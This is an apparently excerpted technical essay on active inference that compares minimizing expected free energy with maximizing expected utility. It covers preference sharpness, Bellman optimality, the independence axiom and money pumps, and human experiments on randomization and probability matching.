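Minimizing G may not minimize the risk, even where G is an upper bound on it. When the designer models the machine's result as noise, the machine has a risk of 0.714 and a G of 1.407, while the small prize has 1.204 for both. An agent with the pure divergence objective would therefore play the machine, but the active inference agent would not.

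Recent work treats the two parts of G as separate corrections to a simpler method called planning as inference, in which a program assumes that it will reach its goal and infers which actions would have led there. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) note in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* that earlier such methods focus on maximizing expected utility and give no explicit value to reducing uncertainty. These programs can also be too optimistic, because assuming success makes lucky events look more likely than they are.

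*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) combines remedies for both problems. One correction penalizes plans that rely on luck, and additional prior distributions, called epistemic priors, make the agent seek information. This construction fits the mutual-information form of G, in which the agent maximizes expected log preference plus a bonus for learning.

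### Preferences outside the model

Researchers also disagree about what C is. Active inference papers often write the preference distribution as P(o), the same symbol they use for the probability that the agent's generative model assigns to an observation. The shared symbol supports the idea that the agent expects to get what it wants and acts to make the expectation come true. In a 2019 paper, Thomas Parr and Karl Friston compare such an agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm prior beliefs.

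*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's predictions and preferences are two different distributions. For example, a hiker in a snowstorm has good reason to predict low temperature readings but no reason to prefer them. The paper therefore gives the agent a forecast distribution for its predictions and a separate target distribution, outside the generative model, for its preferences.

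They also prove that some older derivations place an unwanted restriction on the agent. Suppose the preference distribution and the generative model agree on how likely each observation is in each state, and on how likely each state is after each observation. Then the agent's preferences over states must equal its prior beliefs about them. A hiker who thought they were probably freezing would have to prefer to be freezing. More recent presentations avoid the second assumption, that the two agree on how likely each state is after each observation.

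When the preferences are in a separate target, C works much like a utility function. The designer can set it independently of the facts, and the agent uses it to score its predictions. But because C is a distribution, it has to fit with the rest of the agent's model if it covers both states and observations. Champion and colleagues require it to use the same probabilities of observations given states as the generative model.

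They show with a small example how this limits the agent's preferences. Suppose there are two states and two observations, and each state produces its matching observation with probability 0.6. A designer wants the agent to prefer the first observation with probability 0.8. But even an agent that was certain to be in the first state would see the first observation with probability only 0.6. Solving for the preferred distribution over states gives 2 for the first state and −1 for the second, which aren't probabilities. Only preferences between 0.4 and 0.6 for the first observation give a valid distribution over states. A designer can still build a working agent with a preference of 0.8 over observations alone, but no agent with preferences over states corresponds to it.

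The agent gets credit for different things depending on whether its preferences range over observations or states. With preferences over observations, G has the mutual-information form, but Champion and colleagues find that nobody has derived this version from first principles. The version with preferences over states can be justified by assuming that the agent aims to reach its preferred distribution. Under the shared probabilities, its score is never lower than the first version's. It equals minus the entropy of the predicted states, plus ambiguity, minus the expected log preference over states. The entropy of the states therefore counts in the agent's favor whether or not it will ever find out which state it is in.

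The two versions coincide when each observation identifies exactly one state. Champion and colleagues point out that Friston and collaborators obtain this case by assuming that random fluctuations are vanishingly small. Ambiguity is then zero, and G equals the divergence objective.

Outside that case, Champion and colleagues leave open whether the two versions lead to different behavior. A variation on the fairground machine shows that they can. Suppose the machine always delivers an identical sealed box, which contains the large prize half the time and is otherwise empty. The agent has the same preferences as before, except that they are now about what it owns instead of what it sees. Because the box always looks the same, there is no ambiguity and no information to gain. The agent's score is still 0.714 for the box and 1.204 for the small prize, so it would choose the box even if nobody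 ever opened it.

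## When sharp preferences become reward maximization

If its preferences were four times as sharp, the fairground agent would take the small prize instead of gambling on the large one, as a maximizer of expected log preference would. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa and colleagues prove that sharpening preferences has this effect in general, and show what else an agent needs to maximize reward.

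### The zero-temperature limit

The analysis starts with an agent that observes its state directly and knows how likely each action is to lead to each state. There are finitely many states and actions, and each state s has a reward R(s). The preference distribution C(s) is again proportional to exp(β R(s)), where β is the sharpness.

Physicists use the same formula with β as the inverse of temperature, so they call the limit of infinite β the zero-temperature limit. If three states have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, their preferred probabilities are 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16 when β is 1. When β is 10, they are 0.73, 0.27 and almost zero, and when β is 100, the best state has a probability above 0.9999. If several states tie for the highest reward, C is divided equally among them in the limit.

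Lemma 14 of the paper states that, in this limit, any sequence of actions that minimizes expected free energy also maximizes expected reward. The proof is short. G is just the risk here, because the agent observes its state. Since ln C(s) equals β R(s) minus a constant, ln Z,

G = −H(Q) − β E[R] + ln Z

where E[R] is the expected reward. The last term is the same for every action sequence, so it can't affect their order. Dividing the rest by −β shows that the agent maximizes

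E[R] + H(Q)/β

For a sequence of several actions, R is the total reward along the path and Q is the distribution over paths. The entropy of Q can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, so the entropy term shrinks toward zero as β grows. With finitely many action sequences, there is a fixed gap between the best expected reward and the next best. Once the entropy term is too small to close that gap, only sequences with the highest expected reward can be optimal.

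Even in the limit, the agent isn't indifferent among equally good options, because entropy still breaks ties. Suppose one path is certain to bring the hiker to a hut, and another leads with equal probability to that hut or to a second one with the same reward. The second path has a lower G by ln 2 at any sharpness. Da Costa and his co-authors describe this as keeping options open, but chance picks the hut, so the hiker has no more choice on the second path than on the first.

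The lemma describes the agent's best action as β grows, which differs from giving the agent the limiting distribution. That distribution assigns zero probability to every state except the best, so any policy that might end elsewhere has infinite risk. An agent with this distribution couldn't distinguish a 99 percent chance of the best state from a 50 percent chance. A designer who wants very sharp preferences therefore has to leave a little probability on the other states.

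### Planning more than one step ahead

The lemma compares sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance. Control theory and reinforcement learning use a stricter standard that allows the agent to respond to events. They compare state-action policies, which give the probability of each action in each state at each time. A policy is Bellman optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total future reward from any state at any time.

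Backward induction finds these rules by starting with the last decision and working out the best action in every state the agent might then be in. It uses those results to solve the second-to-last decision, and so on back to the present. Da Costa and colleagues show that every Bellman optimal rule can be obtained this way, so a planner guaranteed to behave optimally has to reach the same answers.

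According to their Theorem 15, the standard active inference scheme is Bellman optimal in the zero-temperature limit when the agent plans one step ahead, but this guarantee doesn't extend to longer plans. With only one decision left, choosing a fixed sequence of actions is equivalent to following a rule that picks each action based on the current state.

A second hillside shows how the scheme can fail. The path on the left leads to one of two clearings, with equal probability. The hut is east of one clearing and west of the other, and the wrong direction leads to open hillside. The hiker will know which clearing it is on arrival. The path on the right leads to a shelter whichever way the hiker turns afterwards. The hut has a reward of 1, the shelter 0.8 and everything else 0.

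The best rule is to go left and then turn toward the hut, which earns a reward of 1. But the standard scheme considers only fixed sequences of actions. "Left, then east" and "left, then west" each reach the hut half the time, so each has an expected reward of 0.5. So with sharp preferences, the hiker goes right and gets 0.8.

The hiker would have done better with milder preferences. Each of the two left-hand sequences has an entropy of ln 2, so the hiker goes left at any sharpness below 2.31. On reaching a clearing, the hiker plans again, knows where the hut is and walks to it. The entropy bonus happens to make up for the scheme's failure to anticipate that the hiker will be able to react, and sharpening the preferences removes the bonus without fixing that failure.

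In a deterministic environment that the agent knows, the standard scheme approaches reward maximization over any finite horizon as preferences sharpen. The agent has nothing to react to, so the best fixed sequence of actions does as well as the best rule. The scheme still adds up the alternatives on each branch, but this stops mattering as preferences sharpen because the exponential for the best sequence outgrows all the others.

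For environments with chance in them, the agent needs the recursive scheme, sophisticated inference. It scores an action by its immediate risk plus the expected free energy of acting as well as possible afterwards:

G(a|s) = KL[Q(s′|a,s) || C(s′)] + the average over s′ of the lowest G(a′|s′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. Theorem 16 states that in the zero-temperature limit this scheme coincides with backward induction, so it is Bellman optimal over any finite horizon. A hiker who used it would go left.

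Proposition 18 extends the lemma to agents that have to infer hidden states. Their G includes ambiguity, which, like entropy, doesn't grow with β, so the same argument applies. If the agent infers the hidden states exactly, the action sequences with the lowest G again maximize expected reward. When sequences tie on expected reward, the agent picks those that spread it across states and give it informative observations. The results for the two schemes also hold, for a one-step horizon in the standard scheme and any finite horizon in the recursive one.

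Exact inference is a hard condition to meet. Da Costa and colleagues point out that published versions of sophisticated inference generally use approximate inference, so the reward an agent obtains depends on how good the approximation is. They also assume throughout that the agent knows the transition probabilities and the rewards.

### How much reward a finite sharpness costs

A working agent has some finite sharpness, and one can bound the reward it gives up. Take a one-step choice in which the agent observes its state, and let n be the number of states. Call the agent's chosen distribution Q and the one with the highest expected reward Q*. Since the agent chose Q,

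E_Q[R] + H(Q)/β ≥ E_Q*[R] + H(Q*)/β

Entropy lies between zero and ln n, so

E_Q*[R] − E_Q[R] ≤ (H(Q) − H(Q*))/β ≤ ln n / β

For example, suppose the agent can choose a sure reward of 1 or an even split between two other states worth 0.9 each. The sure reward scores 1 and the split scores 0.9 + 0.693/β. The agent chooses the split, giving up 0.1 in reward, unless β exceeds 0.693/0.1, or about 6.93. At that value of β, C assigns 0.5 to the best state and 0.25 to each of the others, so both options have a risk of 0.693.

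The bound grows slowly with the number of states. At a sharpness of 100, it is 0.069 for a thousand states and 0.138 for a million. The loss can come close to this bound when the alternative to a sure reward is an even spread over all the other states, because the agent will give up as much as ln(n − 1)/β in reward to get the spread. Over several steps the entropy bonuses add up, so a recursive planner with a horizon of T steps can lose up to T ln n / β.

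### What sets the sharpness

These figures depend on the units of reward. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the agent switches from the split to the sure reward at a sharpness of 0.693 instead of 6.93. Since the unit of utility is arbitrary, a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function determines only a family of preference distributions, one for each value of β.

Suppose each extra paperclip makes an outcome 10 percent more probable in one agent's preference distribution and twice as probable in another's, so that their sharpness is 0.095 and 0.693 respectively. The two agents rank all lotteries the same way if they maximize expected log preference, but if they minimize risk, the first will give up about seven times as many paperclips as the second for the same increase in entropy.

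Sharpness is therefore a separate property of the agent, the rate at which it trades reward for nats of entropy. Its choices among guaranteed outcomes don't reveal that rate, so an observer would have to find the point at which the agent switches between a higher reward and a wider spread of outcomes. Making C proportional to exp(U), as Sajid and colleagues do, still fixes this rate, because it sets the sharpness to 1 in whatever units U has.

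A recent claim that active inference needs no tuning has the same difficulty. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) argue that the theory fixes the weight of information gain relative to reward at exactly 1, because both are in nats. But their agent uses each task's rewards directly instead of the logarithms of preferred probabilities. They do this to avoid calibrating a preference distribution, a step that earlier critics had identified as hidden tuning.

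One of their tasks gives 10 points for a correct choice, −100 for a wrong one and −1 for each attempt to gather information. A point equals one nat only because the designer chose that scale. If the designer had used 1, −10 and −0.1 instead, information would have counted ten times as much relative to reward.

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, shows that if the preference distribution C is proportional to exp(λ times reward), where λ is the sharpness, the agent maximizes expected reward plus 1/λ times information gain. Wei warns that when λ is too low, collecting information can distract the agent from its task.

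### Hard and soft goals in a small maze

Torresan and colleagues tested the effect of sharpness on agents that didn't know their environment in advance. The agents started in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid, and their goal was the bottom right corner. Each agent could see which tile it was on, but had to learn where each move would take it. Each episode had five time steps, which allowed four moves. Of the 256 possible four-move sequences, only the six with two moves down and two to the right reach the goal.

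There were four kinds of agent, with ten agents of each kind, and each agent ran for 200 episodes. Some had hard goals and others had soft goals, which spread the preferred probability over the tiles according to each tile's distance from the target. Half the agents also had intermediate goals.

With intermediate goals, sharp preferences worked best. All ten agents with hard goals reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onward. Those with soft goals learned more slowly, and some still failed in several episodes after the main learning phase. Moves in this maze are deterministic, so no policy can match a soft distribution over tiles. The estimated risks of the sequences all settled between 2 and 4 nats, so they differed little between sequences that reach the goal and those that don't.

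Torresan and colleagues report that, without intermediate goals, agents with soft goals did marginally better, reaching the final goal 15 percent of the time compared with 14.2 percent for agents with hard goals. These figures seem to be shares of all time steps. Since an agent can be on the goal tile only at the last of the five steps, the maximum would then be 20 percent, and the agents would have succeeded in about 75 and 71 percent of episodes. This is weak evidence that soft goals are better, because the difference is small and there were ten agents of each kind.

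Both kinds of agent made mistakes because they often assigned a lower risk to sequences that failed than to sequences that reached the goal. When an agent has rarely tried a sequence, it doesn't know where the sequence leads, so its predicted distribution is spread over many tiles. The entropy term rewards that spread, even though the spread reflects only the agent's ignorance.

Suppose a hard goal puts probability 0.992 on the corner and 0.001 on each of the other eight tiles. A familiar sequence that reaches the corner spends three steps on other tiles, with a risk of 6.91 nats each, and has almost no risk at the last step, for a total of 20.7. An unfamiliar sequence that the agent thinks is equally likely to lead to any tile has a risk of 3.94 nats at each of the four steps, for a total of 15.8. The agent therefore rates the unfamiliar sequence better than the one it knows will succeed.

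An even harder goal would correct this, as the zero-temperature result suggests, but in this example it would have to give each of the other tiles a probability below about one in seven million. Torresan and colleagues instead recommend a softer goal, which gives the agent credit for tiles on the way to the corner. Softening doesn't remove the bonus for ignorance, so it helps only if the credit for getting closer outweighs that bonus.

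Two other parts of the design limited the damage. The agents penalized sequences that explained their observations poorly, which counted against unfamiliar sequences. They also added up probabilities, as in the standard scheme, so the six successful sequences could together outweigh a single bad one with the highest probability.

The mistakes had some value, because an agent that tries an unfamiliar sequence finds out where it leads. The agents without intermediate goals eventually discovered all six routes, while those with hard intermediate goals settled on one and learned less about the rest of the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the first group might cope better if something blocked a path, but they didn't test this.

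### Would designers sharpen the preferences?

A designer who judges an agent by the reward it collects has a reason to make its preferences sharp. Torresan and colleagues note that larger active inference systems often treat the environment's reward as an observation and set high reward as the preferred observation. If such a system has an accurate model and plans recursively, sharpening its preferences brings it closer to the highest possible reward.

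For planners with limited foresight, the sharpest preferences aren't always the best. Cooper and Velasquez compared planners that were identical except for the weight they gave to information gain. Dividing the objective by that weight shows that a weight of 1 is a sharpness of 1, a weight of 5 is a sharpness of 0.2, and a weight of zero is the zero-temperature limit. In one set of tasks, a robot on a grid decides which rocks to collect after checking their quality from a distance. In another, an inspector tests 8 or 16 components for faults. The average rewards were as follows:

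| Task | Reward only (no information bonus) | Sharpness 1 | Sharpness 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid, 3 rocks | 14.00 | 15.67 | 15.67 |
| 7 × 7 grid, 4 rocks | 14.39 | 15.47 | 13.47 |
| 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 11.75 | 19.57 | 20.82 |
| 8 components | −17.85 | −20.60 | −22.82 |
| 16 components | −46.09 | −45.71 | −43.51 |

Each of the three settings did best, or tied for best, in at least one task. No planner could get a higher average reward than one that looked ahead to the end of the task and considered only reward. These planners looked only a few moves ahead, so they missed the later benefits of checks, and the information bonus partly made up for this. With 8 components, the bonus led to more accurate diagnoses, but the extra tests reduced reward by more than the better accuracy raised it. The planner that considered only reward diagnosed 73 percent of components correctly, against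 88 percent at a sharpness of 1, but nearly all its errors were false alarms, which carried a tenth of the penalty for missed faults.

Cooper and Velasquez found that the highest success rates, unlike the highest rewards, required weights of 20 to 200, and they suggest higher weights for safety-critical work. These weights correspond to a sharpness of 0.05 or less. An agent with such soft preferences tests more before committing, which lowers its reward.

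Wei reaches a similar view of the information bonus by mathematical analysis. He compares the standard active inference agent with an ideal planner that accounts for everything it will learn later, and with a naive planner that assumes it will learn nothing more. The bonus lowers the upper limit on how far the standard agent can fall short of the ideal planner. This doesn't prove that the agent does better than the naive planner, since either could fall short by much less than its limit.

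The proof also assumes that both the naive and the standard agent always expect to gain at least 2 nats of information from their next observation. A yes-or-no answer provides at most 0.693 nats, so the assumption excludes many ordinary problems. Wei concludes that this justification for the bonus does not apply to sophisticated inference, which already anticipates later observations, and that the bonus may lead such an agent to gather too much information.

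Simulations of bodily needs give mixed evidence on whether strengthening particular preferences helps. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), a simulated agent with needs such as hunger and thirst gave some preferences more weight than others. In the original environment layouts, this improved survival where the unmodified agent struggled but reduced it where that agent already coped. The pattern didn't hold in additional layouts, because the change didn't help in the ones designed to be difficult. An agent committed to relieving one need also experienced a narrower range of bodily states, and so learned less about the others.

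Soft preferences are useful in these studies mostly because the agents know too little about their environment or can't plan far enough ahead, and a bonus for entropy or information partly compensates. With better models and longer planning, the bonus would increasingly reduce reward without an offsetting gain. A designer interested only in performance would then have reason to sharpen the preferences as the agent improved. Keeping them soft would mean accepting less reward in exchange for something the reward doesn't measure.

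## Preferring a lottery to its prizes: consistency and human choice

An agent that minimizes risk with soft preferences gives up some reward for a wider spread of outcomes. It can also prefer a gamble to each of its possible prizes, which an expected utility maximizer never does.

### A coin flip that beats both prizes

Suppose C assigns probability 0.5 to each of two prizes, A and B, and the agent can take A, take B, or let a fair coin decide. Taking either prize for certain has a risk of ln(1/0.5), or 0.693 nats. The coin flip has zero risk because its predicted distribution equals C. So the agent strictly prefers the flip to either prize, even though the flip can only yield A or B.

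For an expected utility maximizer, a fair coin flip between A and B is worth 0.5 U(A) + 0.5 U(B), which can't exceed the larger of U(A) and U(B). *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) therefore treats a strict preference for randomizing as a violation of expected utility theory.

The condition that fails is von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. For any lotteries L, M and N, and any probability p above zero, it requires that

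if L is at least as good as M, then pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N

The idea is that N is the same on both sides, so it shouldn't affect the comparison. The breach occurs, for example, when C puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B. A for certain has a risk of 0.511 and B for certain has a risk of 0.916, so the agent prefers A. Mixing each option half and half with A reverses the preference. A mixed with A is still A for certain, with a risk of 0.511, but B mixed with A is a fair coin flip between the two, with a risk of only 0.020.

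This happens because mixing lowers risk. If an agent plays lottery L with probability p and lottery M otherwise, the risk of the mixture is the average of the two risks minus the information the outcome would give about which lottery the agent had played. That information is positive whenever L and M differ. For A and B it is ln 2, so the mixture's risk is (0.511 + 0.916)/2 − 0.693 = 0.020, as above. Sharper preferences shrink the effect but don't remove it. With C at 0.99 and 0.01, the agent still prefers a 99 percent chance of A to the certainty of A.

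The standard active inference agent violates the axiom in fewer cases. As with the fairground machine, it gets a bonus for the gamble only if the result is a hidden state that it will discover, such as a coin that has already landed under a cup. If the designer instead models the coin as noise, the agent is indifferent among A, B and the flip in the 50/50 case.

### Paying to flip again

Preferring the flip can lose the agent money once the coin lands. Suppose the agent gets A. Keeping A has a risk of 0.693 and flipping again has a risk of zero, so the agent would pay to flip again. If a dollar is worth 0.1 nats to it, it would pay up to $6.93. Someone could sell it ten flips at $5 each, leaving it $50 poorer and still holding either A or B. Decision theorists call this arrangement a money pump, and many regard being open to one as a sign of irrationality.

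How the agent gets into this position depends on how it plans. The standard scheme predicts a distribution for each future step as seen from the present. For the plan "flip once, then keep the prize", it predicts an even chance of A and B at every later step, so the agent expects to need only one flip. When the coin lands, the agent plans again. Keeping the prize now means having A or B for certain, so it abandons its plan and buys another flip, and it does this every time. A recursive planner avoids this mistake because it anticipates that it will know which prize it holds. It plans to buy a flip at every step and then does so, which is consistent but means paying the same fees.

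Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends agents that violate independence. His best-known example is a mother with one treat to give to her daughter or her son. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The daughter wins the toss, and the son asks for another, pointing out that his mother prefers tossing to giving the treat outright. She refuses because he has had his chance. On Machina's view, a risk that someone has already borne is still relevant to what they should do next.

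The matcher can reason like the mother if it scores its whole plan from before the first flip. Keeping the first result gives A and B half the time each, with a risk of zero. Flipping again only after getting A gives A a quarter of the time and B three quarters, with a risk of 0.131. The matcher therefore refuses a second flip even when it is free.

This makes the agent's choice depend on events that never happened. Suppose one agent won A in a coin flip and another received A as a gift. They have the same preferences and options, yet the winner keeps A and the other pays to flip. The agent also needs a rule for how far back to look. If the agent that received the gift thinks the giver was equally likely to have chosen B, perhaps it has already borne the risk and should keep A. Standard active inference agents plan from their current beliefs and keep no record of what might have happened.

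The economist Peter Hammond proved that an agent must satisfy independence if it cares only about final prizes, carries out its plans and ignores whatever might have happened but didn't. An agent that violates independence must therefore lack at least one of these properties. An agent following the standard scheme doesn't carry out its plans, while Machina's agent takes into account what might have happened. A third option is to deny that only final prizes matter and hold that preferences apply to whole trajectories, meaning everything that happens to the agent along the way.

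If outcomes are whole trajectories, "A after a coin flip" and "A without a flip" are different outcomes. An agent that gives the first a utility of 1 and the second a utility of 0 will flip once and keep the result, as an ordinary expected utility maximizer would. But if outcomes are described in enough detail, any behavior can be described as maximizing expected utility. For example, an agent that buys flips only on Tuesdays could value flips on Tuesdays. Independence therefore rules out no behavior unless we restrict which differences between trajectories make them different outcomes.

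A designer can instead keep the divergence objective and define C over trajectories. Suppose C puts 0.5 on holding A at two successive times and 0.5 on holding B at both. An agent that flips once and keeps its prize matches C exactly. If it gets A, a second flip might produce A followed by B, which has a probability of zero under C, so the agent won't flip again at any price. The agent also has no reason to change its plan, because the divergence for a sequence separates into two parts:

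KL for both steps = KL for the first step + average KL for the second step, given the first

After the first step, the agent still has to minimize the same second part as when it made the plan. It doesn't need to remember the prize it failed to win.

This solution requires more work from the designer, who must assign probabilities to 10^20 sequences if there are ten possible outcomes and twenty time steps. Active inference models usually specify C separately for each step, which treats the steps as independent, and an agent with even preferences at each step will keep paying for coin flips. By its own standard, nobody is cheating the agent, because it prefers a varied sequence and accepts the price. It also violates the independence axiom, because it prefers a coin flip between two trajectories to having either for certain.

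### Does active inference include expected utility theory?

Some proponents of active inference regard expected utility theory as a special case of it. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization*, for example, describes minimizing surprise as an extension of maximizing utility. Kuhn calls this the subsumption thesis. He points out that it would matter a great deal to economists, because the welfare theory behind much economic policy adds up the interests of people who maximize expected utility.

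One of his counterexamples is a version of the T-maze in which the agent has two moves and can leave an arm to correct a mistake. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues had presented this maze as a case where active inference produces caution and a desire for information, and expected utility does not. If the agent guesses correctly, it collects the reward twice, for a total of 2. If it guesses wrongly, it loses 1 and then gains 1, for a total of 0. If it looks at the cue first, it gets 1 for certain. The expected total is 1 whether it guesses or looks first, so an agent that values only expected reward has no reason to look at the cue.

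Kuhn replies that economists rarely assume utility is proportional to reward. If utility is the square root of the total reward, guessing is worth 0.71 and checking the cue is worth 1. If utility is the square of the total, guessing is worth 2 and checking the cue is still worth 1. An expected utility maximizer can therefore be cautious, neutral or reckless here, depending on its utility function.

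The information bonus doesn't separate the two plans either. A guess reveals where the reward is just as surely as the cue does, so the bonus is ln 2 for both. An active inference agent that plans recursively, with log preferences proportional to reward, would also be indifferent between them. If a recursive planner prefers the cue, the preference has to come from the shape of C.

The same is true of Kuhn's paraglider. The active inference agent was indifferent between the two mountains, and a risk-averse maximizer chose the safer one. But a risk-loving maximizer whose utility is the square of height prefers the taller one, by 0.90 to 0.60.

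Putting the same curve inside C removes the disagreement here, because the two paths have equal entropy. Kuhn recognizes that the two accounts could agree if active inference allowed each agent its own utility function. He thinks this is hard to reconcile with the theory's physicalist outlook, in which preferences are supposed to follow from what kind of thing the agent is. But active inference researchers already estimate a separate set of preferences for each person when they model human choices.

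The curve helps less when the options have different entropies. Suppose the path up the 1 km mountain succeeds with probability 0.9 and the path up the 1.5 km mountain with probability 0.5. With the square root of height as utility, the lower mountain has an expected utility of 0.900 and the taller one 0.612, so an expected utility maximizer takes the lower. A matcher with the same utility inside C and a sharpness of 1 adds the entropies, 0.325 and 0.693, for totals of 1.225 and 1.305, so it takes the taller. It takes the lower one only if its sharpness exceeds about 1.28.

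Changing the curve doesn't remove this difference in general. If C gives some probability to at least two prizes, the matcher will prefer a lottery with exactly those probabilities to getting any one prize for certain, which an expected utility maximizer never will. Active inference contains expected utility theory as a limit, since a designer can put any utility function into C and sharpen C indefinitely. But at any finite sharpness, a pure matcher and an expected utility maximizer can disagree.

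### Hungry students and mixed snacks

If people also like lotteries more than their prizes, matching might describe them better than expected utility does. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues tested this in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (2015). Their subjects were 20 students at the University of Salzburg who had agreed not to eat for at least three and a half hours. Each student rated 18 snacks, and the experimenters kept the six in the middle of that student's ranking, so that nobody was playing for a favorite.

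In each of 300 trials, the student chose between two sets of one to four different snacks. At the end, the computer picked one trial, and the student received one snack at random from the set they had chosen in that trial. In half the trials, the two sets had similar expected utilities but different numbers of snacks. Expected utility theory predicts nearly random choices in those trials, whereas a matcher should favor the larger set.

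The researchers first used a regression to predict each choice from differences in expected utility, entropy and the variance of the utilities. Most students favored larger sets, and the effect of entropy was significantly positive for 14 of the 20 and significantly negative for three. A model that included entropy had a 0.99 probability of being the more common one in the population, or 0.92 when the comparison used only trials with similar expected utilities.

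They then compared two complete models of choice: a divergence model, which minimized the divergence, and an expected utility model, which left out the entropy term. Each model had its own estimates of each student's preferences and precision. On a measure of fit that penalized extra parameters, the divergence model scored −4,680 and the expected utility model −4,957, with higher scores being better. The divergence model fitted 15 of the 20 students better, though for two of the 15 the difference was less than one point.

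The total depends heavily on student 11, who accounts for 182 of the 276 points between the models. Across the other 19 students, the divergence model leads by 95 points. The expected utility model fitted five students better, one of them by 95 points. Schwartenbeck and colleagues base their conclusion on a method that limits the influence of outliers, so student 11 doesn't decide the result. The divergence model's advantage also depends on letting precision vary between people. When the researchers fixed precision at the same value for everyone, the totals were −5,171 for the divergence model and −5,167 for expected utility.

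When the two models made clearly different predictions for a trial, students chose as the divergence model predicted 75 percent of the time. The researchers had fitted both models to the same choices they used for the test, so this result is weak evidence of how well either would predict new ones.

A simpler explanation is that people like larger sets. Every snack in a set was equally likely, so entropy was the logarithm of the number of snacks, and the experiment couldn't distinguish a preference for entropy from a preference for more items on the screen. A second experiment has the same limitation. Nineteen students chose between sets of colors and then saw one of the chosen colors as a square for four seconds. They preferred sets with more colors. No reward was involved, which rules out hunger as the reason, but curiosity or boredom could produce the same choices.

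Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the preference for larger sets as keeping one's options open, but the computer, not the students, chose from the set. The experiment is good evidence that many people want something besides expected utility in this task, but it doesn't show that they give it the weight it has in KL[Q||C].

### Guessing which light will flash

Psychologists have a much older example of people who appear to match, called probability matching. Suppose a light flashes at random, on the left 70 percent of the time and on the right 30 percent, and someone has to guess where each flash will appear. Always guessing left is correct 70 percent of the time. Many people instead guess left on about 70 percent of trials, which makes them correct only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the divergence objective could explain this behavior.

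The explanation works only if the person has preferences about which side they guess. Suppose instead that C puts 0.9 on a correct guess and 0.1 on a mistake. Always guessing left has a risk of 0.154, and guessing left 70 percent of the time has a risk of 0.348. Nobody can be correct 90 percent of the time in this task, and always guessing left gets as close as possible, so minimizing risk leads the agent to maximize.

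Matching could also come from the rule for choosing policies. If the agent samples a guess with probability proportional to exp(−G), where G is the risk of that guess, it picks left 71 percent of the time with these preferences. The entropy term has no effect here because both guesses have the same entropy, so an agent with the evidence objective would do the same if it also sampled. Matching of this kind would therefore be evidence of noisy choice, and it couldn't support one objective over the other.

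Critics have also questioned how robust probability matching is. In *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching* (2000), Nir Vulkan surveyed experiments with repeated choices between two options and found disagreement about what the term means and whether the data support it. *A Re-examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* (Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy, 2002) reports three experiments in which people received large payments, regular and meaningful feedback, and long training. Large proportions of them learned to choose the better option every time, and all three factors contributed. If people had a stable preference for matching, better feedback and more practice should have helped them match instead.

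Some matching may come from a search for patterns. A person who suspects that the flashes follow a hidden sequence will base their guesses on possible sequences, and any sequence that fits the past flashes would contain about 70 percent lefts. This search would be sensible even though there is no pattern to find. Exploration is a weaker explanation when the light shows the correct answer whichever side the person picks, because their choice doesn't affect what they learn. It is more plausible in tasks where people see only the result of the option they chose.

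Another experiment suggests that part of the behavior is a mistake about repeated choices. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen asked people to make the same choice 20 times and paid them for one of the 20. According to Agranov and Ortoleva, a substantial share of people mixed their answers, even in probability matching tasks where one option was clearly better. In a second version, people learned after each choice whether it was the one that counted, and stopped when it was. Mixing then fell significantly in the matching tasks, but not in choices between lotteries where neither was clearly better.

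### Choosing differently on purpose

People often choose differently when an experimenter offers them the same lotteries more than once. Their tastes may have shifted, or they may have made a mistake. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested a third explanation, that people vary their choices deliberately.

The experimenters recruited 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the first part, they asked each question several times, mixed in with other questions, without telling the students it would repeat. In a later part, they asked each question three times in a row and told the students beforehand. They paid for only one randomly chosen round from the two parts, so a student couldn't collect both lotteries by alternating between them.

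Ninety percent of the students gave different answers to at least one of the spaced questions. When the repetitions were consecutive and announced, 71 percent still did. On difficult questions, students typically took seven seconds to answer the first time and two seconds for each repetition, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. This left little time to reconsider, which suggests that they were carrying out a plan. Two independent coders classified students' answers to a final questionnaire. They agreed on 52 of the students who had switched, and 41 of these said they had switched deliberately. Most of the 41 mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in how risky the lotteries were. Only one student claimed to have been indifferent.

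In one round of each spaced question, the students could also pay one token, or five cents, to have a computer flip a coin between the two lotteries. Twenty-nine percent bought a flip at least once. An expected utility maximizer wouldn't, because the better lottery is worth at least as much as the flip and costs nothing. A satisficer who is indifferent between two acceptable options would have no reason to pay either. The students who paid did what the matcher does when it holds prize A, though they weren't offered a series of flips one after another.

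The effect persisted under other conditions. When the stakes were ten times as high, 13 of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology switched answers between announced repetitions of the same question. In other experiments, 34 percent of people choosing between payments at different dates switched, as did 42 percent of people dividing money among themselves and two others. Agranov and Ortoleva's 2022 survey also describes applicants to German universities who had to submit several rankings at once, knowing that only one, chosen at random, would count. Fourteen percent submitted inconsistent rankings when they had no strategic reason to.

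The interpretation rests on Agranov and Ortoleva's assumption that a person's tastes stay the same during three consecutive questions. They say that their data can't exclude random changes of taste between questions. But such changes wouldn't explain why some people paid for the coin flip, since someone with a definite preference at that moment would choose the lottery they preferred.

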